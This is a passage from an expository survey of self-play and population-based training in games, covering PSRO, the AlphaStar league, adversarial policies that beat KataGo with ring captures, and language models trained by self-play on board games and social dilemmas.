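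With neural networks, a round may end without improvement because training failed, even though a better policy exists. If the trained responses fall short of the true best responses by up to δ, the bound becomes 2(ε + δ).

The number of rounds depends on how many policies the equilibrium includes. In rock-paper-scissors it includes all three moves, so the pool must contain all three. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that the equilibrium includes fewer policies in many longer games, depending on how much information is hidden. Filling in the payoff table also takes computation, because K policies for each of n players produce Kⁿ entries. With 20 policies each, that means 400 match-ups for two players and 8,000 for three. Each new policy may also have to relearn the basics of the game.

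An exact equilibrium of the table is not always the best training mixture, because it can leave out some policies, and the next policy then never learns to handle the situations they lead to. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy in the pool a minimum probability. In Leduc hold'em, exploitability was lowest when they spread 40% of the probability evenly over the pool, the highest share they report, but 10% worked best against fixed opponents.

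*Deep cognitive hierarchies*, a more efficient approximation used for laser tag, trains a fixed number of levels in parallel, each against a mixture of opponents from its own and lower levels. It estimates the mixtures during play instead of storing a full table. With ten levels, the loss from swapping partners fell to 5.5% on small2, 8.2% on small3 (though the published averages imply 13%) and 15.0% on small4. On small4, players from different runs scored 15.90 together, up from 5.71, and players from the same run scored 18.72, slightly less than the original pairs.

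Five levels did almost as well as ten on small4, with a loss of 15.6%, but three levels had a loss of 24.6%. These gains required far more training, since ten levels for two players means 20 learning processes instead of two. Each test also paired the new players with others trained by the same method, so the results are weak evidence of how they would do with players trained by other methods.

These figures are for a player that draws from its whole mixture of policies. Using only the top-level policy raised the loss to 14.7% on small2 and 27% on small3, but lowered it to 11.8% on small4. A developer who releases a single network may therefore lose part of the benefit of the pool.

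In Leduc, Lanctot and colleagues compared both methods with a neural-network version of fictitious play. The pool methods improved faster at first, but fictitious play ended with lower exploitability, meaning it would lose less to a worst-case opponent. The pool methods scored higher against fixed opponents, including a random player and a near-equilibrium one. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that the pool methods' policies had learned to recognise and punish the flaws of weaker players, much as the restricted responses of Johanson and colleagues do.

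In *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021) extend PSRO beyond two-player zero-sum games. Their version works for any number of players and provably converges to an equilibrium. They suggest solving the table for a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a shared signal recommends a policy to each player and no player gains by ignoring it, as with drivers at a traffic light. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), which belongs to the same family of methods, uses large language models to generate interpretable policies.

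### AlphaStar's league

In the video game StarCraft II, players build an economy and an army and try to destroy the opponent's base. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, each chosen from about 10²⁶ possibilities. Players see only part of what the opponent is doing. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained an agent called AlphaStar to play the game (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019).

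AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. It then played against other agents, with a penalty for moving too far from human play. The researchers expected that with plain self-play, in which an agent plays against its latest version, the agent would learn quickly but cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Playing all past versions equally often avoids this, but it wastes most games on opponents that the agent already beats. Vinyals and colleagues therefore introduced *prioritised fictitious self-play*, which chooses a frozen opponent B for agent A with probability proportional to

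(1 − P[A beats B])ᵖ.

The exponent p controls how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. Suppose a league has 900 players, and A wins 95% of its games against 899 of them but always loses to the last one. If A plays them all equally often, it meets the player it always loses to in about 0.1% of its games. The formula raises this to 2% with p = 1 and 31% with p = 2. As p grows, training moves from maximising the average result towards maximising the worst result within the league.

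An opponent that always wins may teach a struggling agent very little, as Timbers and colleagues found with their chess exploiter. For such cases, Vinyals and colleagues weighted each opponent by x(1 − x), where x is the agent's chance of beating it. This favours opponents of about the agent's own strength.

The league had three kinds of learner, all of which regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the pool.

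*Main agents* are the ones meant for use after training. They played 35% of their games in plain self-play and 50% against prioritised past players from the whole league. The other 15% were against past main agents they could no longer beat and past main exploiters, or were more self-play if there were no such opponents.

*Main exploiters* were trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents. An exploiter that won less than 20% of its games could first practise against earlier versions of them. Once it beat all three main agents more than 70% of the time, or reached its time limit, it added a copy of itself to the league and restarted from the imitation-trained network so that it could find a different weakness next time.

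*League exploiters* looked for strategies that beat every player in the pool. They trained against prioritised past players from the whole league, and each time one added a copy of itself to the pool, it had a 25% chance of restarting. No main exploiter trained against them, so their strategies could be easy to beat as long as they exposed a gap in the pool.

Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters to test a finished policy. The league uses exploiters throughout training, and the main agents then practise against the strategies the exploiters find. The league also gives its learners different roles, whereas PSRO trains every new policy against the same mixture.

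The full league had three main agents, one for each of the game's races, plus three main exploiters and six league exploiters. It trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. Each of the 12 learners used 32 specialised processors, for a total of about 46 processor-years. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to follow the same design with one main agent and four exploiters. Its system generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from them at 1/30 of AlphaStar's speed.

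### Which parts of the league mattered

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts separately in shorter runs on one map, with one race. Their first comparison used only main agents and varied how opponents were chosen. The rating measures strength against a set of test agents. The last column shows an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents during training | Rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
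|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Prioritised past versions | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version (plain self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced a strong agent that forgot how to beat some of its predecessors. On average, at least one past version won more than half its games against it. Playing only past versions prevented forgetting but slowed learning, while a half-and-half mixture of the two methods did well on both measures. Ratings alone would show a developer almost no difference between the half-and-half agent and the plain self-play agent. By the researchers' rating formula, the first should beat the second in only about 52% of games.

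The second comparison added the exploiters. Its last column shows *relative population performance*, for which Vinyals and colleagues cite Balduzzi and colleagues (2019). This is the expected result when two groups of players compete and each uses its equilibrium mixture, so a group with an unprotected weakness scores badly.

| League | Rating of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
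| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

The exploiters improved the main agents as well as the league as a whole. The gain of 284 rating points corresponds to winning about 76% of games against the agent from the league without exploiters. Some of this gain may come from extra computation, because each exploiter needs its own training. The test agents also included 20 early league exploiters from the full league, which may favour main agents that had practised against similar players.

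The lowest win rate covers only past versions of the agent, and relative population performance covers only players that already exist, so neither measure includes an opponent trained specifically to beat the finished agent.

The league's variety also depended on human games, which supplied strategies that self-play would have been unlikely to find. An agent trained without human data had a rating of 149, lower than the game's built-in "very easy" opponent at 418, while an agent trained only to imitate human games reached 936. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse at first if it tries aircraft, because it can't yet use them well, so random exploration rarely discovers a good air strategy.

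### Opponents from outside the league

Vinyals and colleagues also trained 17 held-out opponents, each to follow a particular human strategy, such as an early attack with flying units. During the 44 days, the main agents beat a growing share of them. The main exploiters became less successful too, which is stronger evidence of robustness because they were learning to beat the current main agents. Their decline shows that weaknesses became harder to find, but the exploiters had limited time before each restart and could have missed some.

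AlphaStar's final agents played under anonymous accounts on the game's official online service, where they won 61 of 90 games and ranked above 99.8% of human players. Their opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar and could not study it over many games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play.

### When one opponent is enough

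In some games, training against a single fixed adversary would produce a robust policy. Suppose that every policy π has a skill s(π), and that only skill matters:

V(π, σ) = s(π) − s(σ).

In a *transitive* game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The learner can't change its opponent's skill, so its best response to any opponent is the most skilful policy available. Training against the latest version of itself also works, because each version that beats the previous one does at least as well against everyone else.

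Most games have styles as well as skill. If c(π, σ) is the advantage that one style has over another, the payoff becomes

V(π, σ) = s(π) − s(σ) + c(π, σ).

Suppose a game has three styles arranged in a circle, and each has a 1-point advantage over the next. If every style can reach the same top skill, the most skilled players are in effect playing rock-paper-scissors. A learner needs opponents of all three styles to discover that it should mix them. With more styles in the circle, the pool must be more varied.

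The need for variety may shrink at high skill if some styles stop being competitive. In the same example, suppose one style can reach a skill more than 2 points higher than the others. A learner could gain at most 2 points by switching from a losing style to a winning one, so the strongest style is the best response to every opponent. A pool might therefore matter most in the middle of training, when many styles are still viable, and less at high skill.

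The AlphaStar league gives some support to this idea. Vinyals and colleagues searched it for cycles of three players in which each beats the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3,000,000 cycles that included an exploiter and only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. The larger number of exploiters cannot easily explain the difference. If a quarter of the players were main agents, the same share as among the learners, and every group of three were equally likely to form a cycle, nearly 50,000 cycles would have contained only main agents.

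High skill is only one possible reason why cycles were scarce among the main agents. These agents trained specifically to beat their predecessors, with extra games against any they could no longer beat, so the scarcity may reflect this training more than the structure of StarCraft. The exploiters also show that other styles remained available. Some used narrow strategies that a prepared opponent could defeat but that still beat main agents that had not practised against them.

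## Go: superhuman self-play that weaker players can beat

AlphaStar's designers added exploiters to its league because they expected plain self-play to leave weaknesses. Self-play also left weaknesses in Go programs, even though both players see the whole board and the programs were already far stronger than any human. In 2022, researchers trained an opponent that beats one of the best of these programs in almost every game but loses to novices.

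### How KataGo learns

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. A player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns only from games against itself. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that it overtook ELF OpenGo, an earlier superhuman program, after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors. ELF had needed thousands of processors for two weeks.

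KataGo's neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A procedure called *Monte Carlo tree search* uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, adding one position at a time. Wherever it is KataGo's turn, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

V̄(c) + α · p(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c)).

V̄(c) is the average win estimate over the positions explored after c, and p(c) is the network's probability for that move. N is the number of positions explored from the current one onwards, n(c) is the number of those that follow c, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that look good so far, and the second favours moves with high p(c) that the search has hardly tried. On the opponent's turns, the search subtracts the second term and follows the lowest value. Each added position is a *visit*, and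 more visits usually mean stronger play.

After each game, training shifts the network's move probabilities towards the moves that the search ranked highest and its win estimates towards the actual result. The same network plays both sides, so this is self-play in the narrowest sense.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) estimates that the strongest KataGo network of the time played like a weak professional without search and better than any human with more than 128 visits per move. The estimates chain together results between programs and people, assuming that strength is transitive. They are weak evidence of KataGo's worst-case value, since none of those opponents trained to beat it.

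### An opponent trained against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues used the approach that had beaten the simulated humanoids, freezing KataGo and training a new adversary against it. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. The adversary learned only from its own moves. When its search reached a position where KataGo was to play, the search took a move from KataGo's network instead of assuming that KataGo would play like the adversary.

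Wang and colleagues started the untrained adversary against an early, weak version of KataGo so that it would have some wins to learn from, and moved it to a stronger version whenever its win rate passed a threshold. Once the adversary could beat the strongest network playing without search, they gave KataGo increasing amounts of search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

The first adversary exploited the way a game of Go ends, which is when both players pass. It claimed one corner and left a few stones scattered through KataGo's territory. KataGo passed as if it had won, but under the scoring rules it had trained with, the scattered stones kept that territory from counting. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could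 no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They trained a second adversary against the patched program. It found a different weakness, which also existed in the unpatched KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

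The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout. Search clearly helps KataGo, but 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo 1 billion visits in five positions where it had made a mistake with 1 million, and it still chose a losing move in all five. This may be partly because the adversary had learned to set deeper traps. Against 10 million visits, it captured the decisive group about 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, versus 6.4 for an earlier version of the adversary facing 1,600 visits.

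Training the second adversary took 2,223 GPU-days on Nvidia V100s. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, based on a low estimate of KataGo's total. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later revised the share to 10%. An earlier version of the adversary, with about half the training, already won 94% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

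The adversary is bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it as both Black and White, and a public server where it played more than 2,300 games ranked it at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. But the adversary beats KataGo, which would beat the novice, so the three are related as in rock, paper, scissors.

If the previous section's argument about styles is right, such circles should become rare at high skill. Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence against this, and it does show that a superhuman player can be part of a circle. But the adversary has little general skill, so strong conventional players could still be ranked fairly consistently among themselves, even though a high rank would not imply robustness.

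### The ring

The second adversary wins with what Wang and colleagues call a *cyclic* attack. The adversary first places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside, gradually fills the empty points next to it, and captures the whole ring at once. KataGo could usually escape by capturing the small group inside, which would break the encirclement. Tseng and colleagues say an amateur would find this defence virtually every time.

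KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

People can carry out the attack too. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the same public server, without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. The weakness is therefore a general strategic error, and exploiting it doesn't require a precise sequence of moves that only a computer could find.

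Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's moves, and even the best human players almost never beat either program. People using the attack by hand have beaten both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai.

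### Hand-built positions

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. The share grew to a few tenths of a per cent as players reported new examples. KataGo still played both sides, but some games now started from a stored list of positions.

This worked well against the old adversary. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website with the researchers' game records, KataGo's May 2023 network beat it in 94.1% of 2,000 games without search. With 32 visits per move, the network won all 50 games. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, it won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits per move, again by capturing a ring.

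Tseng and colleagues also trained adversaries against later KataGo networks. A retrained adversary beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Another, which started from a much earlier stage of the original adversary's training, learned a new attack. It induced KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and the rule against repeating earlier positions then prevented KataGo from recapturing. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but was much less effective when KataGo searched more.

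The developer added positions from both attacks to the training list. By May 2024, the first adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% and the gift attack's from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which built a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A list of positions covers only the attacks that someone has already found, so Tseng and colleagues automated the cycle of attack and repair, starting from the original KataGo and cyclic adversary. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then froze KataGo and trained the adversary until it won again or used up its budget.

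After nine rounds, KataGo reliably beat all the adversaries it had trained against, as long as it used some search. It had become slightly weaker at ordinary play, and the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. Both were still far above human level.

The last adversary, which no version of KataGo had trained against, beat the final program in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries that were not part of the nine rounds. One left many of its own stones in *atari*, open to immediate capture, and the other passed on its first few moves. Both won more than 80% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096.

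All these adversaries captured rings. The rings differed in size, location and the shape of the group inside, but to a human player they were easy variations on one trick, and someone who could stop one could almost certainly stop them all.

### A vision transformer

KataGo uses a *convolutional* network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so distant parts of the board influence each other only after several layers. A *vision transformer* divides the board into small patches, and each layer can combine information from all of them. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer from scratch by self-play to test whether the convolutional design caused the weakness.

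The transformer program reached roughly the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. It had never trained on cyclic positions. Even the original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a version of that adversary retrained against the transformer won 78% at 65,536 visits.

The table compares the new attackers. The last column is calculated from the published GPU-days and excludes the compute used to train the network each attacker started from.

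| Program attacked | New attacker | Attacker's win rate (program's visits) | Attacker's total compute, as a share of the program's | Extra training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 47% (4,096) | 13% | 4% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 13% | 3% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) | 6% | 5% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 9% | 0.7% |
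| After nine rounds | Last adversary | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 26% | 4% |
| After nine rounds | Atari | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 5% | 4% |
| After nine rounds | Early passing | 91% (512), 5% (4,096) | 9% | 0.7% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 78% (65,536) | 467% | 73% |

The transformer's percentages are high because it was trained for only 563 GPU-days, compared with more than 25,000 for each of the other programs. Its result is useful as a test of the network design, but it doesn't show that the attack took little compute.

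### Why self-play missed the ring

In self-play, KataGo learns only from positions that two copies of KataGo reach. Competent players have little reason to create the positions that these adversaries aim for, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this is why the passing trick worked. Just before the end of those games, KataGo predicted a win by 135 points on average but was about to lose by 86. The adversary's network, which had trained on such games, predicted the result almost perfectly. The success of the hand-built positions against the old adversary also suggests that KataGo had lacked the right examples.

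Self-play's narrow range of positions explains how the weakness arose better than it explains why the weakness survived nine rounds. By then KataGo had played thousands of games against cyclic attacks, and all of those games were still in its training data. It had learned to handle the rings it had seen but still misjudged slightly different ones.

Another explanation is that opponents with the same weights have the same blind spots. If KataGo's network wrongly treats a ring as safe, the copy playing the other side makes the same mistake and doesn't attack it. Neither copy loses a game because of the error, so training never corrects it. Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that an opponent identical in strength and reasoning may discourage exploration and leave the program stuck in a local equilibrium.

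One experiment by Tseng and colleagues fits this account. They started an adversary from KataGo's own weights, which should have given it a large head start, but its win rate did not improve over 50 million training steps. Adversaries with other starting points had made clear progress by then. This was a single run, and the researchers acknowledge that the adversary might have improved later.

However, programs trained separately by the same method can still share a blind spot. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and the vision transformer each had their own weights and learned from their own games, but all of them could be beaten with rings. A developer who wants an opponent with different blind spots may have to train it differently, for example by rewarding it only for beating the frozen program.

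The no-regret guarantees do not apply to KataGo, because nothing in its training bounds regret and users play against the latest network, not an average of past ones. Their absence removes a reason to expect robustness but does not explain this particular failure. KataGo also did not cycle as self-play did in rock-paper-scissors, since each new version in the nine rounds still beat the earlier adversaries. Its difficulty is in finding the right moves, not in randomising among them, because in a finite game where both players see everything, some policy without randomness achieves the game value.

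The network might also represent large groups wrongly. Tseng and colleagues report that KataGo's developer suggested convolutional networks learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, which fails for larger groups. The vision transformer's mistakes are evidence against convolution as the cause. It even misjudged a ring on an 11-by-11 board, where having too few layers should matter less, though Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

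A wrong rule could still arise in either design. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one with a broken ring. The activity was similar up to layer 25 but differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26. Training on hand-built positions changed those channels much as breaking the ring did. This suggests that the network makes a fairly specific error when it processes rings, but it doesn't explain how training produced that error.

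With more self-play, the transformer and a convolutional network trained for comparison became stronger but also more vulnerable to the original adversary. This suggests that the weakness is not a leftover from early training that further self-play would correct.

### Could more rounds work?

A reader's comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggested that KataGo might almost have the right concepts, with one or two bugs that adversarial training could fix, or that every repair might leave room for another exploit. The evidence since then is mixed. Apart from the gift attack, nearly all the successful attacks on defended programs were cyclic, meaning they used rings of stones. KataGo's developer stressed that this was true even of the atari attack and the attack on the transformer. This suggests one persistent flaw more than an endless series of unrelated ones, but nobody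 has yet shown how to remove it.

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the researchers' own summary, reports that the new attacks took more compute to train than an attack on an undefended KataGo. After nine rounds, the atari and early-passing adversaries stopped improving while they still rarely won at 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at that level. A developer could reasonably count this as progress, especially if attackers have little compute.

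How much more compute an attack needs depends on whether the attacker can start from an existing adversary. The oblong-ring adversary needed only 293 GPU-days of extra training because it started from an adversary built for an earlier network. That is less than a third of what its predecessor had needed against the December 2023 network, even though KataGo's developer had added new defences in the meantime. Tseng and colleagues attribute the difference to a slow training schedule and bad luck in the earlier run, rather than to the newer network being easier to beat. But once someone publishes an adversary, later attackers can skip most of the training.

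More rounds might still succeed. In the nine rounds, the defence took 282 GPU-days and the attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. KataGo learned to beat each new adversary quickly, so a faster way to produce varied attacks would allow many more rounds with the same compute. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely.

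A developer following this plan would need a reliable way to tell when to stop. In rounds five, six and eight, the new adversaries did badly against KataGo when it used as few as 16 visits, which could have suggested that the defence was working. But the last adversary beat the KataGo versions from all of those rounds, even when they used 4,096 visits. The earlier adversaries had probably got stuck on poor versions of the attack.

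Tseng and colleagues also suggest changing self-play, for example with policy-space response oracles or the equilibrium-seeking method behind DeepMind's Stratego program. With either method, a program might discover rings without anyone supplying them. They did not test this in Go, nor did they test the larger KataGo networks that began to appear in May 2024.

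## Language models in board games and social dilemmas

Self-play made KataGo superhuman but left it vulnerable to the ring attack, so a strong player can still be exploitable. Self-play could have a *curriculum benefit*, where the learner improves because its opponent stays at its own level, and a *robustness benefit*, where training removes mistakes that a new opponent could exploit. Most experiments with language models as players measure the curriculum benefit.

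### Kuhn poker against four opponents

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Guertler and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open language model, on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a trading game called Simple Negotiation. The winner gets 1 point, the loser gets −1 and a draw gives 0, so all three games are zero-sum. One network plays both seats, and a prompt specifies which player it is. Its weights are updated after each batch of games and used for both seats in the next batch, so the model always plays against its current self.

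A player's seat can give it an advantage, as moving first does in tic-tac-toe. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average of the reward for each seat in each game, and reinforce a player's choices according to how far its reward exceeded that average. When the model trained by self-play without this correction, its written reasoning shrank from 3,500 characters to almost nothing and its score on mathematics tests fell from 35% to 12% within about 200 updates.

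One experiment compared opponents by training four models on Kuhn poker for 400 updates with the same settings. The first model played against itself, the second against a program that makes random legal moves, the third against Mistral-Small-3, and the fourth against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite.

Training against the random program collapsed, even though the program is a very weak player. The program never makes an invalid move, so the learner had to write a valid move on every turn to win, which it rarely did. Mistral and Gemini sometimes made invalid moves, which gave the learner some wins to learn from.

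| Update | Model trained against Gemini: wins against Gemini | Self-play model: wins against itself 16 updates earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

A model that had stopped learning would still win about half its games against its recent self. The steady self-play win rates therefore do not confirm that the opponent kept pace, though Liu and colleagues read them that way.

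Results against a common opponent are more informative. After self-play on Kuhn poker alone, the model won 48.5% of its Kuhn games against Gemini, up from 21.5% before training. It had not trained against Gemini, although Liu and colleagues used results against Gemini to choose the best models. The model trained against Gemini won more, 62.5%, as expected of a policy moving towards a best response. The self-play model also improved at games it had not trained on. Its win rate against Gemini rose from 20.5% to 39.1% at Connect Four and from 16.7% to 24.9% at Liar's Dice.

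On reasoning tests, self-play did better than any of the fixed opponents. The self-play model scored about 40% in mathematics and 45% in general reasoning, 5 and 3 points more than the next best model, which was trained against Gemini. Self-play also raised the average over eight tests to 41.6%, from about 33% for the untrained model. Part of that gain may come from learning to write out reasoning and answer in the required format, which the model trained against Gemini also had to learn. The gaps of 5 and 3 points are therefore a better measure of the effect of changing the opponent.

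### Why a beaten opponent stops teaching

Suppose a learner wins a share p of its games and there are no draws. Its average reward is 2p − 1, so a win exceeds the average by 2(1 − p) and a loss falls short of it by 2p. The average size of these differences, which drive the learning, is

p · 2(1 − p) + (1 − p) · 2p = 4p(1 − p).

If p is the learner's probability of winning, 4p(1 − p) is 1 when the players are equal, 0.19 when the learner wins 95% of its games, and zero when it always wins or always loses. AlphaStar's league used the same expression, without the factor of 4, to favour opponents of similar strength. Self-play keeps p near one half automatically.

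Learning can also stop while the learner still loses some games. In poker, even a best response loses with bad cards. These losses still produce updates to the policy, but the updates cancel out on average because no other strategy would earn more against this opponent. The policy may still have many weaknesses, but fixing them would not raise the score because the opponent never exploits them.

Liu and colleagues think the Gemini-trained model reasoned less well because it overfitted to Gemini's fixed strategy. A late start could also explain part of the gap, since they report no effective learning before update 128, almost a third of the way through training. Both explanations concern how much the model learned from its opponent, so the experiment is evidence for the curriculum benefit, but a higher mathematics score isn't evidence that a model would be harder for a new opponent to exploit.

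### Weaker, equal and stronger opponents

*Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) varied the opponent's strength more systematically. Qwen2-7B-Instruct played 1,000 games each of Breakthrough (a simple relative of chess), Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker, Liar's Dice and Nim. Its opponent was a random player, a copy of itself, or one of six versions of Monte Carlo tree search. Before training, it won 56.6% of games against the random player, about half against itself, 35.2% against the weakest search and 5.4% against the strongest.

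SCO-PAL rates each move by how often the player who made it in that position went on to win. It first trains the model to imitate moves that were followed by a win more than half the time, and then to prefer those moves to the rest.

Zhang and colleagues tested the trained models against the random player, the strongest search opponent, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Self-play improved results more than training with either weaker or stronger opponents. It raised the average win rate from 32.2% to 50.1%, and the win rate against GPT-4 from 28.4% to 54.8%. The self-play model had not trained with any of the four test opponents, yet it outperformed models that had trained with the random player or the strongest search opponent.

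Their explanation is that uneven games keep following the same winning lines, so the learner sees fewer different moves. Against a strong opponent, most of the learner's moves also get a bad rating. To test whether the amount of data mattered, they enlarged the set of games against the weakest search to the size of the self-play set, and the results got worse. But they enlarged it by repeating existing examples, so the test doesn't show whether new games would have helped.

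In this comparison, the self-play opponent was a frozen copy of the untrained model. The learner collected its games before training on them, so this opponent was as fixed as the others. It never adapted, so its advantage must have come from being at the right level. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the process, with each new model playing its predecessor. The win rate improved at first but declined slightly in the third round, which they attribute to overfitting.

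The results also allow a rough check of robustness. In tic-tac-toe, perfect play secures at least a draw, which counts as half a win. The self-play model scored 10.1% against the strongest search, so its exploitability was at least about 40 percentage points. In the version of Nim tested, a perfect player who moves second always wins, so perfect play guarantees 50% when the players alternate seats. The self-play model won none of its Nim games against the search, so its exploitability was 50 percentage points, the maximum possible.

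The model's average against the strongest search rose from 5.8% to 10.6%, but Kuhn poker accounts for more than four fifths of that increase. Zhang and colleagues also report that regret fell by a third in Nim and by 28% in tic-tac-toe. They interpret this as progress towards equilibrium, but even if it was, the model was still far from it.

### Measuring the robustness benefit

*Beyond Reasoning* reports a direct test of robustness for Solly, a Liar's Poker agent. New exploiters won about 1 unit a round against a checkpoint with 10,000 steps of self-play, and their winnings tended to fall as Solly gained experience.

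Rudolph et al. (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released programs that compute exact exploitability for five large games. In more than 7,000 training runs, methods based on fictitious play, double oracle and counterfactual regret minimisation (a no-regret method for games such as poker) did no better than generic policy-gradient methods. SPIRAL also trains with a policy-gradient method, so it could plausibly reduce exploitability too. Researchers could check this for a single hand of Kuhn poker by sampling how often the model bets with each card and computing the best response.

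### When both players can gain

The zero-sum theorems do not cover *social dilemmas*, games in which selfish behaviour leaves the players worse off as a group. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a player more points in any single round, but both players get fewer points if they both defect than if they both cooperate. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) uses a repeated version in which mutual cooperation gives each player about 3 points a round and mutual defection gives 1.

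In this game, always defecting has zero exploitability. No opponent can push its score below 1, and no policy can guarantee more than 1 because the opponent might always defect. But two players who follow this policy earn a third of what they could. Preparing for the worst case makes sense in a zero-sum game, because an opponent that maximises its own score also minimises the learner's. In a social dilemma, however, an opponent may do better by cooperating, and a policy designed for the worst case misses the gains from cooperation.

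Convergence to equilibrium does not solve the problem either. In a repeated social dilemma, mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium. If the game is likely enough to continue, cooperation between players who would punish a defection is also an equilibrium, and it is much better for both of them. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium.

Piche and colleagues also designed Trust-and-Split, a game with conversation. Each player has a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages about their hands, and then each proposes how many coins to take. If the proposals add up to more coins than there are, the game divides the coins in proportion to the proposals.

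With ten coins, the players earn the most together when the one with the winning hand takes them all, scoring 100 points while the other scores nothing. Over many rounds, each averages 50 points per round. If both always ask for all ten coins, each gets five, and the average falls to 27.5. A player with the losing hand gains 5 points by asking for everything, but the other player loses 50.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each player maximises only its own reward against a copy of itself, led to greedy play in all the games. This happened with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, even though some started out fairly cooperative. In Trust-and-Split, the models told the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins.

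### Advantage Alignment

Training both players to maximise their combined reward produces cooperation, but greedy players can exploit it. Piche and colleagues instead adapted a method that *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) introduced, which changes how strongly training reinforces each action. Let Aₜ be the learner's *advantage* in round t, meaning how much better it did than expected, and Bₜ the other player's. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to Aₜ. Advantage Alignment uses

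Aₜ + βγ · Bₜ · Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k} Aₖ.

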